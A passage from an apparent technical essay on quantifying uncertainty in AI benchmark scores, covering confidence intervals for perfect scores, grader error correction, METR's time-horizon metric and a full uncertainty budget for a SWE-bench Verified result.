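The stated uncertainty of a score near 0 or 100 percent can be misleading even with a perfect grader. In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI reports a score of "100.0 ± 0.0" for GPT-5.5 on OTIS-AIME 2025, a set of 30 mathematics problems. The binomial formula used for GPQA Diamond gives a standard error of zero when every answer is right. But a model with a true accuracy of 98 percent would get all 30 problems right 55 percent of the time, so a perfect score does not rule out occasional mistakes.

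Several other methods give sensible intervals. The table assumes one answer per problem.

| Method | 95 percent interval for 30 right out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 100 to 100 |
| Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) | 88.4 to 100 |
| Wilson | 88.6 to 100 |
| Beta, uniform prior, symmetric | 88.8 to 99.9 |
| Beta, uniform prior, shortest | 90.8 to 100 |
| Beta, Jeffreys prior, symmetric | 92.0 to 100.0 |

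The exact binomial method finds the lowest accuracy that gives a 2.5 percent chance of 30 right answers in a row. Solving $\theta^{30} = 0.025$ gives 88.4 percent. The Wilson method calculates the standard error from each candidate accuracy instead of the observed score, so the standard error doesn't fall to zero when the score is perfect. In that case, the Wilson lower limit is $n/(n + 1.96^2)$.

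The beta intervals need a prior, which is a distribution for the true accuracy assumed before seeing the results. A uniform prior treats every accuracy as equally likely, while the Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives more weight to values near 0 and 100 percent. Switching from one to the other moves the lower limit of the symmetric interval by 3 percentage points. With a perfect score on only 30 problems, the choice of prior matters enough that an evaluator should state it or show the results for both.

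CAISI probably used more than one answer per problem. It gives GLM-5.2 a score of 98.6 percent on the same test, which is impossible with 30 answers. All five scores in that row, and their standard errors, are consistent with 210 answers from seven runs of each problem, treated as independent. If GPT-5.5 got all 210 right, the exact method gives a lower limit of 98.3 percent for benchmark accuracy. For generalized accuracy, the safe lower limit is still 88.4 percent, because repeated runs may provide no information about other problems.

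### Small benchmarks

The normal approximation can fail even when a score is not perfect. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions, with true accuracies drawn uniformly from 0 to 100 percent. At 100 questions, nominal 95 percent intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed answers, also had poor coverage. Resampling cannot help with a perfect score because every new sample contains only right answers.

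The normal interval does worse than that average when the true accuracy is near 0 or 100 percent. A model with a true accuracy of 98 percent has a 13 percent chance of a perfect score on 100 questions under the binomial distribution, and the normal interval then has zero width and excludes the true accuracy. Its coverage at that accuracy is about 87 percent. The choice of method matters less away from these limits and with more questions. For GLM-5.2's 181 right answers out of 198 on GPQA Diamond, the normal interval is 87.5 to 95.3 percent and the Wilson interval is 86.7 to 94.6 percent.

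Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single score. Their main simulation favours the Bayesian method because it draws the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior, which guarantees correct coverage on average over that distribution. When they drew the accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as those based on the normal approximation. Wilson intervals also performed well and use no prior, so one can reject the normal approximation without accepting Bayesian statistics. For more complicated designs, such as several questions about each passage, only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every sample size they tried.

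Mathematics and coding evaluations often use another bounded score, pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 40 percent of attempts at a problem has a pass@8 of 98.3 percent, and one that succeeds on 60 percent has a pass@8 of 99.9 percent, so a 20-point difference in success rate shrinks to 1.6 points. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes estimating the underlying success rate instead, using a Dirichlet prior, which extends the beta distribution to more than two categories of answer. This gives an average and an interval from simple formulas, even when scoring awards partial credit. In simulations with known success rates, the method found the correct ranking of models with fewer samples than pass@k needed.

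The paper also advises evaluators not to declare a winner when two models' intervals overlap. This rule is simple but stricter than necessary. If two independent scores have the same standard uncertainty $u$, their 95 percent intervals overlap until the scores differ by $3.9u$, although a difference of $2.8u$ is significant at the 5 percent level. Comparing the models question by question usually makes even smaller differences significant.

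### Whether the grader's error rates transfer

Lee and colleagues show that an evaluator can measure $q_1$ and $q_0$ once and reuse them for a new model, even if its accuracy differs from the old one's, provided the grader still passes the same share of right answers and fails the same share of wrong ones. Those shares may change if the new model writes in a style the grader is more likely to fail, or makes mistakes that are harder to spot.

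Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU whose answer key gives the true accuracies. Two AI graders read the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answer removed, and judged whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler estimated the graders' error rates from Qwen's answers and used them to correct both models' scores. With Mistral Large as the grader, the differences between the models, in percentage points, were:

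| Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw grader scores | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| 95 percent interval after correction | −49.3 to −19.4 | −15.6 to −3.0 |

The correction made both comparisons worse, and neither interval contains the true value. In biology, the grader passed 99 percent of Qwen's right answers but only 75 percent of Gemma's. In mathematics, the rates were much closer, at 95 and 89 percent, and the difference in $J$ between the models was not statistically significant, so checking $J$ alone would not have ruled out using the same rates for both models.

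Fiedler also derives the size of the error. If the true rates for a new model differ from the borrowed ones by $\Delta q_1$ and $\Delta q_0$, the corrected score is off by

$$\frac{\theta\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta)\,\Delta q_0}{J}$$

where $J$ is calculated from the borrowed rates. In the example with a true accuracy of 81.25 percent, suppose the grader passes only 90 percent of the new model's right answers instead of 95. The corrected score is then too low by 5.1 points, more than the combined standard uncertainty of 3.3. A low $J$ magnifies the error, which is why the biology comparison went so badly wrong.

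These graders were much worse than the one in the example, with values of $J$ in biology and mathematics from 0.09 to 0.67, compared with the example's 0.80. Part of the reason may be that the graders' instructions didn't match the answer key. Fiedler told the graders to pass only reasoning that was accurate and sufficient, but counted an answer as right if its final letter was correct. A grader that rejected a lucky guess because the reasoning was bad was therefore following its instructions, but Fiedler counted the rejection as a mistake.

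The grader's error rates also vary with the subject. When Mistral Large graded Qwen's answers, it marked 80 percent of the wrong ones as incorrect in engineering but only 34 percent in law. An evaluator should therefore measure the rates for each model and on the kind of questions the test contains.

If people can mark some of the new model's own answers, the evaluator does not have to borrow error rates. Fiedler's preferred method, PPI++, starts with the share of those answers that people marked right. It then adds a multiple of the difference between the grader's pass rate on the whole test and its pass rate on the hand-marked answers. When the grader is poor, the multiple shrinks towards zero and the result relies mostly on the human marks. In mathematics, PPI++ gave differences within about 1 point of zero. In biology, it put the right model ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

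An evaluator who has to borrow rates measured on another model can include the risk that they don't fit the new model as a Type B component of the budget. In mathematics, $q_1$ differed between the models by 4 points for one grader and 6 for the other. If the rate for a new model could lie anywhere within 5 points of the borrowed one, a rectangular distribution gives a standard uncertainty of 2.9 points. Adding this to the linear budget raises the combined standard uncertainty from 3.3 to 4.4 points. This allowance would be far too small in a case like biology, where the rates differed by more than 20 points.

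### Whether the human labels are right

The correction treats the human labels as correct. Unlike the gauge block laboratory's standard, these labels usually come without a stated uncertainty. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on the labels, or that they have an accepted procedure for settling disagreements.

Small labelling mistakes can matter as much as the components already in the budget. Suppose 3 of the 100 answers that people marked as right were actually wrong, and that the grader was as likely to catch them as any other wrong answer. Then some of the grader's apparent mistakes were correct decisions, and the true $q_1$ is about 97.5 percent instead of 95. The corrected accuracy falls from 81.25 to 78.8 percent. The evaluator could have a second group of people mark a sample of the same answers to estimate roughly how common such mistakes are, then add a component for them.

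Mistakes that people and the grader share are harder to find. If the same persuasive wrong answers fool both, they count as successes. The grader then appears to catch more wrong answers than it does, and the corrected score is too high. Comparing the grader with the same people again would not reveal the problem, so the evaluator would need an independent check, such as running the code or having a specialist work out the answer without seeing the model's.

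## METR's time horizon: uncertainty of a nonlinear metric

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, reports its best-known result as a length of time instead of a percentage. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds on half its attempts. The model itself usually takes much less time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the metric. A horizon is easier to picture than a score of 70 percent, but calculating it requires timing people as well as testing models, and assuming a curve that relates the human times to the models' success rates.

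### From passes and failures to a time

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, and the longest take up to 30 hours. METR pays experienced professionals to do the tasks and times them. The length $t$ of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. A model attempts each task six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure.

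METR fits a logistic curve to these results, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

At $t = h$ the success rate $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50 percent horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any other success rate:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The average slope in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) is equivalent to a $\beta$ of about 0.87 here. At that slope, the odds of failure rise 1.8-fold with each doubling of task length, and the 80 percent horizon is a fifth of the 50 percent horizon. Claude Opus 4.6's horizons of 12 hours at 50 percent and about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80 percent imply a shallower slope of 0.59.

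The slope determines the sensitivity coefficient. Near the crossing point, a change of $\Delta p$ in the success rate shifts $\ln h$ by $4\Delta p/\beta$. One percentage point therefore changes the horizon by about 5 percent at the average slope and 7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. METR has to estimate this coefficient from the same noisy results as the horizon.

### Resampling families, tasks and runs

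METR calculates its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study with a new set of tasks. The 228 tasks belong to 79 families of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes. METR draws families at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks from each chosen family in the same way, then draws runs from each chosen task, and fits the curve to the resulting sample. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times to get a 95 percent interval. The procedure resembles the GUM's Monte Carlo method, but it draws from observed results instead of assigned distributions.

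Resampling whole families matters because tasks in the same family tend to be easy or hard together. The choice of tasks also contributes far more uncertainty than variation between runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Resampling at all three levels (families, tasks and runs) probably makes the interval slightly too wide, because the spread between families already includes some of the random variation from the tasks and runs within them.

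The interval is lopsided because calculating the horizon involves dividing by an uncertain slope. Suppose the data fix a model's success rate on 4-hour tasks, and the best estimate of the slope puts its horizon at 12 hours. If the true slope is a third steeper, the horizon is 9 hours, but if it is a third shallower, the horizon is 21 hours. Long tasks that the model fails constrain the slope. When a model passes nearly everything, there are few such tasks, and some bootstrap samples contain hardly any. The curve fitted to those samples crosses 50 percent far beyond the longest task in the suite.

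### The published estimates

Kwa and colleagues estimate a time horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and about 110 minutes for o3 (April 2025). For Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added in December 2025, Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* gives METR's estimate as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, added in February 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit of that interval is 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower limit is less than half of it.

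In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. METR's newest results appeared on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a post whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the updated suite has much longer tasks, that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

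### Errors in the human times

The bootstrap treats every task length as exact. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) compared repeated attempts by different people and found that 80 percent of single attempts fell within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length. Where METR had no usable attempts, a researcher or expert estimated the length, and 80 percent of those estimates fell within a factor of 4. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29 percent of the tasks have estimated lengths.

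These errors do not simply average out. The longest tasks in a noisy list are likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated, so a model that passes them gets too much credit. METR tried to measure the bias by adding extra noise to the task lengths, seeing how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to no noise at all. For Claude Opus 4.6, this gave the following horizons in hours (the first column is calculated from METR's percentage changes):

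| Curve | As fitted | Corrected for noise | Corrected, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, METR's standard | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, same slope for all models | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Weibull | 11.2 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

METR warns against relying on these values. Overall, it judges the reduction to be about 30 percent for the best models and considers anything from 0 to 60 percent possible.

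Another bias makes the horizon too short. METR times tasks using only successful human attempts, and often fewer than half of the attempts at the longest tasks succeed. People who would have needed much longer tend to give up, so the recorded times are too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If the two corrections can simply be multiplied, they nearly cancel, and a 12-hour horizon becomes about 11.5 hours.

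An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor is worse, because it multiplies the horizon by that factor too, and adding tasks does not reduce it. The choice of people can produce such an error. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix some faults in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. METR's definition addresses this by specifying that the times describe someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, but a different group of freelancers could still be faster or slower. ErnestScribbler found that a shared error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

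### The assumed curve

Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability. Fitting the curve to them makes it shallower, which raises the 50 percent horizon and lowers the 80 percent horizon. METR showed the effect by altering Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

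METR then tried eleven other ways to fit the results. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and raised the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent. The curve with one slope for all models best predicted results on families left out of the fit. Much of the disagreement between curves seems to come from noise in the human times, because the four curves' estimates in the table above range from 8.4 to 12 hours before the correction but only from 6.8 to 7.9 hours after it.

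METR also fixed a mistake in its software, which until March 3, 2026 included a penalty that made all the slopes too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were hardly easier for models than 30-minute tasks. The curves they fitted instead predicted held-out results better than the single-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures, though many of the differences were small. For models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, some of their horizon estimates fell outside METR's 95 percent intervals. For the strongest models, the two kinds of curve nearly agreed.

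### Tasks, harness and scoring

The bootstrap accounts for random selection of tasks from a larger collection of similar ones, but not for differences between that collection and real work. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or irreversible mistakes. Each additional messiness point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, which at the average slope shortens the horizon by roughly 30 percent. METR's tasks average 3.2 points, and writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

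A few tasks can strongly affect a model's estimated horizon. When METR left out the 34 publicly available tasks, most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40 percent, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of this drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five long machine-learning tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine.

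METR chooses a harness for each model after trials on a small separate set of tasks, so resampling the final results can't show how the model would have done with another harness. Messing's estimate of the variation between harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, would correspond to an uncertainty of about 24 percent in Claude Opus 4.6's horizon.

Automatic scoring creates a larger problem for anyone who wants to know what work people would accept. METR says that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. If reviewers rejected one in five passing solutions at every task length, acceptance would fall to 50 percent where the automatic pass rate is 62.5 percent. The horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 would then be about 5 hours instead of 12. If reviewers rejected half, the horizon would be zero, because even a model that passed every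 short task would have only half of its work accepted.

### A budget for one horizon

Errors in a time horizon $h$ are easier to combine as factors than as hours, so this budget for Claude Opus 4.6 uses $\ln h$. A standard uncertainty of 0.10 in $\ln h$ is about 10 percent of $h$. The measurand is the model's horizon on tasks like METR's when it runs in a typical harness and its work has to be acceptable to a reviewer.

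| Source | Evaluation | Evidence | Standard uncertainty of $\ln h$ | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families, tasks and runs | Type A | Interval of 5.3 to 66 hours | 0.64 | 49% |
| Shared error in human times | Type B | Limits of a factor of 2.3 either way | 0.48 | 27% |
| Noise in individual human times | Type B | Reduction of 0 to 60% | 0.26 | 8% |
| Reviewers' rejections | Type B | Assumed: 0 to 20% of passes | 0.25 | 7% |
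| Harness | Type B | 3.5 points, from Terminal-Bench | 0.24 | 7% |
| Curve | Type B | Reduction of 0 to 35% | 0.12 | 2% |
| Combined | | | 0.92 | 100% |

The first entry is the width of METR's interval on the logarithmic scale, divided by 3.92. The entries with limits have rectangular distributions. With $k = 2$, the expanded uncertainty is a factor of about 6 in either direction, compared with 3.6 for the first entry alone.

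Several entries in the table are rough. The 20 percent limit on rejections is an illustration, and treating a factor of 2.3 as a firm limit is a judgement. If that factor were treated as a standard uncertainty instead, it would be the largest entry. The ranges for noise, rejections and the curve all extend downwards from the estimate, so a laboratory following the GUM would correct the estimate as well as widen the interval. Because the effects of noise and the curve overlap, it would also avoid correcting for the overlap twice. A better calculation would redraw the human times, the curve and the harness effect within every bootstrap sample. This would preserve the lopsided shape of the distribution, which a single standard uncertainty doesn't show.

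The limited set of tasks dominates this budget, as METR also concluded, but for the newest models the balance has probably shifted toward the human times. Longer tasks constrain the slope better, but Cotra notes that their lengths are more often estimated than measured. By METR's figures, one such estimate has a standard uncertainty of 1.05 on the logarithmic scale, compared with 0.45 for the average of three timed attempts. At a horizon of a working week, the human times may therefore contribute as much uncertainty as the choice of tasks.

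### The dispute over precision

*How to game the METR plot* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a few long tasks and the assumed logistic curve largely determine the estimates. METR's own tests on Claude Opus 4.6 support this. METR staff don't claim much precision for single models either. One of them, Cotra, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally and says the benchmark can hardly distinguish capable models at that level.

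METR answers doubts about its modelling by arguing that reasonable alternatives mostly give estimates within its intervals, which are already very wide. This is true for recent AI models, but the intervals are still incomplete. An interval that allows only for the choice of tasks must widen when another source of error is added, even if that source alone would not push the estimate outside it. Nguyen and Fithian's results for weaker AI models show that the choice of curve alone can sometimes push the estimate outside the interval.

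METR has a better defence of comparisons between models, because much of the error cancels in the ratio of two horizons measured on the same tasks, as in the paired comparisons on GPQA Diamond. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the same tasks, so they may be distinguishable even though Opus 4.6's 12 hours lies well inside the interval for Opus 4.5. METR's intervals can't show this cancellation because METR resamples each model separately. Kwa and colleagues were accordingly more confident in the trend than in any one horizon, and estimated a doubling time of 207 days with an interval of 166 to 240.

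ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports them, since the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. Even a shared error of a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the recent pace. But an error that grows with task length would not cancel. If METR assigned its best people to the hardest tasks, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short ones, and the true trend would be steeper. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

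Forecasts are also uncertain, even when the past trend is well measured. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves that matched the results equally well but gave very different forecasts. Moss also argued that METR's 80 percent horizons were wrong by a factor of ten. METR ran tests the following month and found a smaller problem. Other curves at most doubled the horizons, and correcting for noise in the human times added perhaps another 20 percent.

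## A full budget for one published SWE-bench Verified score

In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 87.1 ± 1.5 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Each problem in this benchmark is an issue reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the project's developers fixed the issue. The model's change to the code, called a patch, counts as a solution only if it passes tests that the model never sees. OpenAI selected 500 such problems in 2024, and CAISI used 489 of them.

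CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the system prompt, the harness and the token budget. Other researchers have found tests that reject correct patches, and signs that models have memorized solutions. The ± 1.5 includes none of these effects. A GUM-style budget can include them all, but most of the entries have to be Type B and some of the numbers assumed.

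### The measurand and the item line

The measurand is the share of similar problems that Opus 4.8 would solve if the tests were fair, the model had never seen the solutions, and the harness and token budget did not limit its performance. A patch that passes the tests counts as a solution. If the measurand were instead the model's score on problems like these as they stand, under CAISI's settings, the budget would have only the line for items and runs.

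That line is the easiest to calculate. A score of 87.1 percent corresponds to 426 of 489 problems, and the binomial formula used for GPQA Diamond gives a standard uncertainty of 1.5 points, which matches CAISI's figure. CAISI describes the score as the percentage of relevant test cases passed, but it probably marked each problem as solved or not, because partial credit would normally produce a smaller uncertainty. The 1.5 points already include run-to-run variation.

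The measurement equation adds a correction for each remaining effect to CAISI's score $x$:

$$y = x + c_\text{harness} + c_\text{tests} - c_\text{memory}$$

All the sensitivity coefficients are 1 or −1.

### Harness and token budget: limits with a best guess

CAISI used a basic agent from the evaluation software Inspect and limited it to 500,000 weighted tokens per problem, with repeated input weighted much less than output. Anthropic reports 88.6 percent for the same model, averaged over five runs of all 500 problems at maximum reasoning effort. The two scores differ by 1.5 points.

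Factors other than the harness may account for part of that gap. If Opus 4.8 always solved the 11 problems that CAISI left out, Anthropic's result on the other 489 would be 88.3 percent, and if it never solved them, 90.6 percent. The gap on the same problems could therefore be from 1.2 to 3.5 points. Chance also affects scores, as repeated runs of this benchmark by Bjarnason and colleagues showed for weaker models. The gap is larger, at 4.3 points, for Mythos Preview, the other Claude model in CAISI's table. CAISI gives it 89.6 percent and Anthropic 93.9 percent.

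This evidence supports a best guess of 1.5 points. For limits, an evaluator could assume that CAISI's settings did not help the model and that they cost Opus 4.8 no more than the 4.3 points seen for Mythos Preview. Limits with a best guess call for a triangular distribution. With limits $a$ and $b$ and a peak at $m$, its mean and variance are

$$\frac{a+b+m}{3} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{a^2+b^2+m^2-ab-am-bm}{18}$$

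With a lower limit of 0, an upper limit of 4.3 and a best guess of 1.5, the correction is +1.9 points with a standard uncertainty of 0.9. The correction is larger than the best guess because the upper limit is further from the best guess than the lower limit is.

### Faulty tests: limits only

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In 26 others, the tests checked for behaviour that the problem did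 not describe.

The 82 problems make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark, but adding 16.4 points to CAISI's score would give more than 100 percent. Opus 4.8 must have passed some of the faulty problems. If the 489 problems have the same share of faults (an assumption), about 80 are faulty and 409 are sound. The model failed only 63 problems in total, so it passed at least 17 faulty ones. If it passed $m$ of them, its score on the sound problems is

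$$\frac{426-m}{409}$$

An evaluator with a list of the faulty problems could count $m$ from the question-level results. Without one, the evaluator has to set limits on $m$. If the faulty problems were no harder than the rest, Opus 4.8 would have passed about 70 of them and the score would need no correction. The other limit comes from GPT-5.2, which OpenAI found had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82, GPT-5.2 passed 38 percent of the faulty problems. Opus 4.8 is a stronger model, so it probably passed at least the same share, or 30 or more of the 80. With $m = 30$, the score on sound problems is 96.8 percent, a correction of 9.7 points.

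The audit gives no reason to think any value between these limits is more likely than another, so the distribution is rectangular. The correction is the midpoint, +4.9 points, with a standard uncertainty of 2.8 points.

### Contamination: expert judgement

Contamination means that a model's training data included the problems or their solutions. SWE-bench is especially prone to it because its problems come from public projects. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some original fixes from memory. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

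It is much harder to determine how many points this adds to a score. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the benchmark's projects without changing what the code did. They reworded the problems, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote some of the code. Scores fell for all four models they tested:

| Model | Original score (%) | Disguised score (%) | Drop (points) |
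|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8 | 35.6 | 11.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 | 14.4 |

Gemini's drop, the largest, is not comparable with the others because Chen and colleagues tested Gemini only on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming had by far the largest effect of the four changes on GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, but it may make code harder to understand whether or not a model has memorized it. In one example, `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, which tells a programmer less about what the code does.

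As a check, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 problems created after GPT-5.4 mini's release, and the model's score on them stayed at 17.3 percent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been about 4 points, and a single score on 110 problems has a standard uncertainty of 3.6 points.

Anthropic screened its models' patches for signs of memorization. At the threshold it chose, the screen removed 8 to 15 percent of the problems from each of three versions of SWE-bench, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concluded that memorization did not explain the improvement. But subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels the effect of any memorization they share, and that effect is still present in each model's own score.

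Knowing where things are in a project is not proof of contamination either. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Liang and colleagues that models could name the right file up to 76 percent of the time in SWE-bench, but also up to 53 percent of the time for files outside it. Some familiarity is a real skill, since a programmer who knows Django, one of the 12 projects, will fix Django bugs faster, and so will a model. The contamination line should include only the advantage from having seen these particular problems or their solutions.

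None of these results sets firm limits for Opus 4.8, so the evaluator needs structured expert elicitation. The organizer defines the quantity precisely and gives every expert the same evidence. The organizer then asks each expert separately for an estimate and a range, so that the most confident person doesn't set everyone's estimate. Afterward, the experts compare their reasons and may revise their answers before the organizer combines them.

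The numbers in this example are assumed, because no such panel has met. Suppose three experts put the inflation at 2, 4 and 6 points, each with a standard uncertainty of 2. The lowest estimate gives most weight to Anthropic's screening, and the highest takes DeepSeek's drop at face value. If the experts count equally, the combined variance is the average of their own variances plus the variance of their estimates:

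$$u^2 = 2^2 + \frac{(2-4)^2+(4-4)^2+(6-4)^2}{3} = 6.7$$

The correction is −4.0 points with a standard uncertainty of 2.6. Dividing 2 by √3, as if the experts' estimates were independent repeated readings, would give 1.2 points. That is too small because all three experts rely on the same studies.

### The combined budget

| Line | Evaluation | Distribution | Correction (points) | Standard uncertainty (points) | Square | Degrees of freedom |
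|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items and runs | Type A | Binomial, 426 of 489 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 488 |
| Harness and token budget | Type B | Triangular, 0 to 4.3, peak at 1.5 (limits assumed) | +1.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 8 (assumed) |
| Faulty tests | Type B | Rectangular, 0 to 9.7 (limits assumed) | +4.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 8 (assumed) |
| Contamination | Type B | Panel of three experts (assumed) | −4.0 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 2 (assumed) |
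| Combined | | | +2.8 | 4.2 | 17.6 | 10 |

The corrected score is 89.9 percent with a combined standard uncertainty of 4.2 points, nearly three times the published 1.5. The items and runs contribute 13 percent of the variance, so testing Opus 4.8 on an unlimited number of similar problems would only reduce the uncertainty from 4.2 to 3.9 points.

The last column shows how much the evaluator trusts each standard uncertainty, by the same rule as in the gauge block budget. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, gives some idea of how reliable the faulty-test line is. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, and two separate reviews examined them. The review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 27.4 percent of the benchmark broken. The review by software engineers,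 five to a task, found 34.1 percent broken.

Those two figures have a standard deviation of about 15 percent of their average. An error of that size in the number of faulty problems would change the width of the faulty-test line by roughly the same percentage. The choice of limits is also uncertain, so the table uses 25 percent, which gives 8 degrees of freedom. The contamination line has 2 degrees of freedom, equivalent to a standard uncertainty reliable only to 50 percent.

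The Welch–Satterthwaite formula combines these into 10 effective degrees of freedom, which raises the coverage factor for 95 percent from 1.96 to 2.23. The expanded uncertainty is 9.4 points, giving an interval from 80.5 to 99.3 percent. CAISI's ± 1.5 is a standard uncertainty, so the comparable expanded uncertainty is 1.96 × 1.5, or ± 3.0 points.

### Correlation between the lines

The total of 4.2 assumes that the lines are independent, which is doubtful for faulty tests and contamination. If Opus 4.8 memorized more solutions than the budget assumes, it would also have passed more of the faulty problems, because it could recall the missing function name. OpenAI saw this with GPT-5.2, which recalled from a project's release notes a parameter that the tests required but the problem did not clearly ask for. The upward correction for faulty tests would then be smaller and the downward correction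 for contamination larger, and both changes would lower the corrected score.

The two corrections are therefore positively correlated, and the covariance term increases the total. With an assumed correlation of 0.5, it adds 2 × 0.5 × 2.8 × 2.6, or about 7, to the variance, and the combined standard uncertainty rises from 4.2 to 5.0 points. With a correlation of 1, it would be 5.7. JCGM advises making the shared influence a separate input, so the evaluator could estimate how much the model has memorized and calculate both corrections from that estimate. A Monte Carlo calculation would work better here than the linear formula because the upper end of the interval is so close to 100 percent.

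### Which assumption matters most

The measurand so far counts every patch that passes the tests as a solution, but tests can also be too lenient. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined passing patches from three older coding agents. SWE-bench normally runs only the test files the original fix changed. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8 percent of the passing patches failed. They also generated new tests to find patches that behaved differently from the original fix, and inspected a sample by hand. They estimated that the agents' scores were 6.2 percentage points too high overall.

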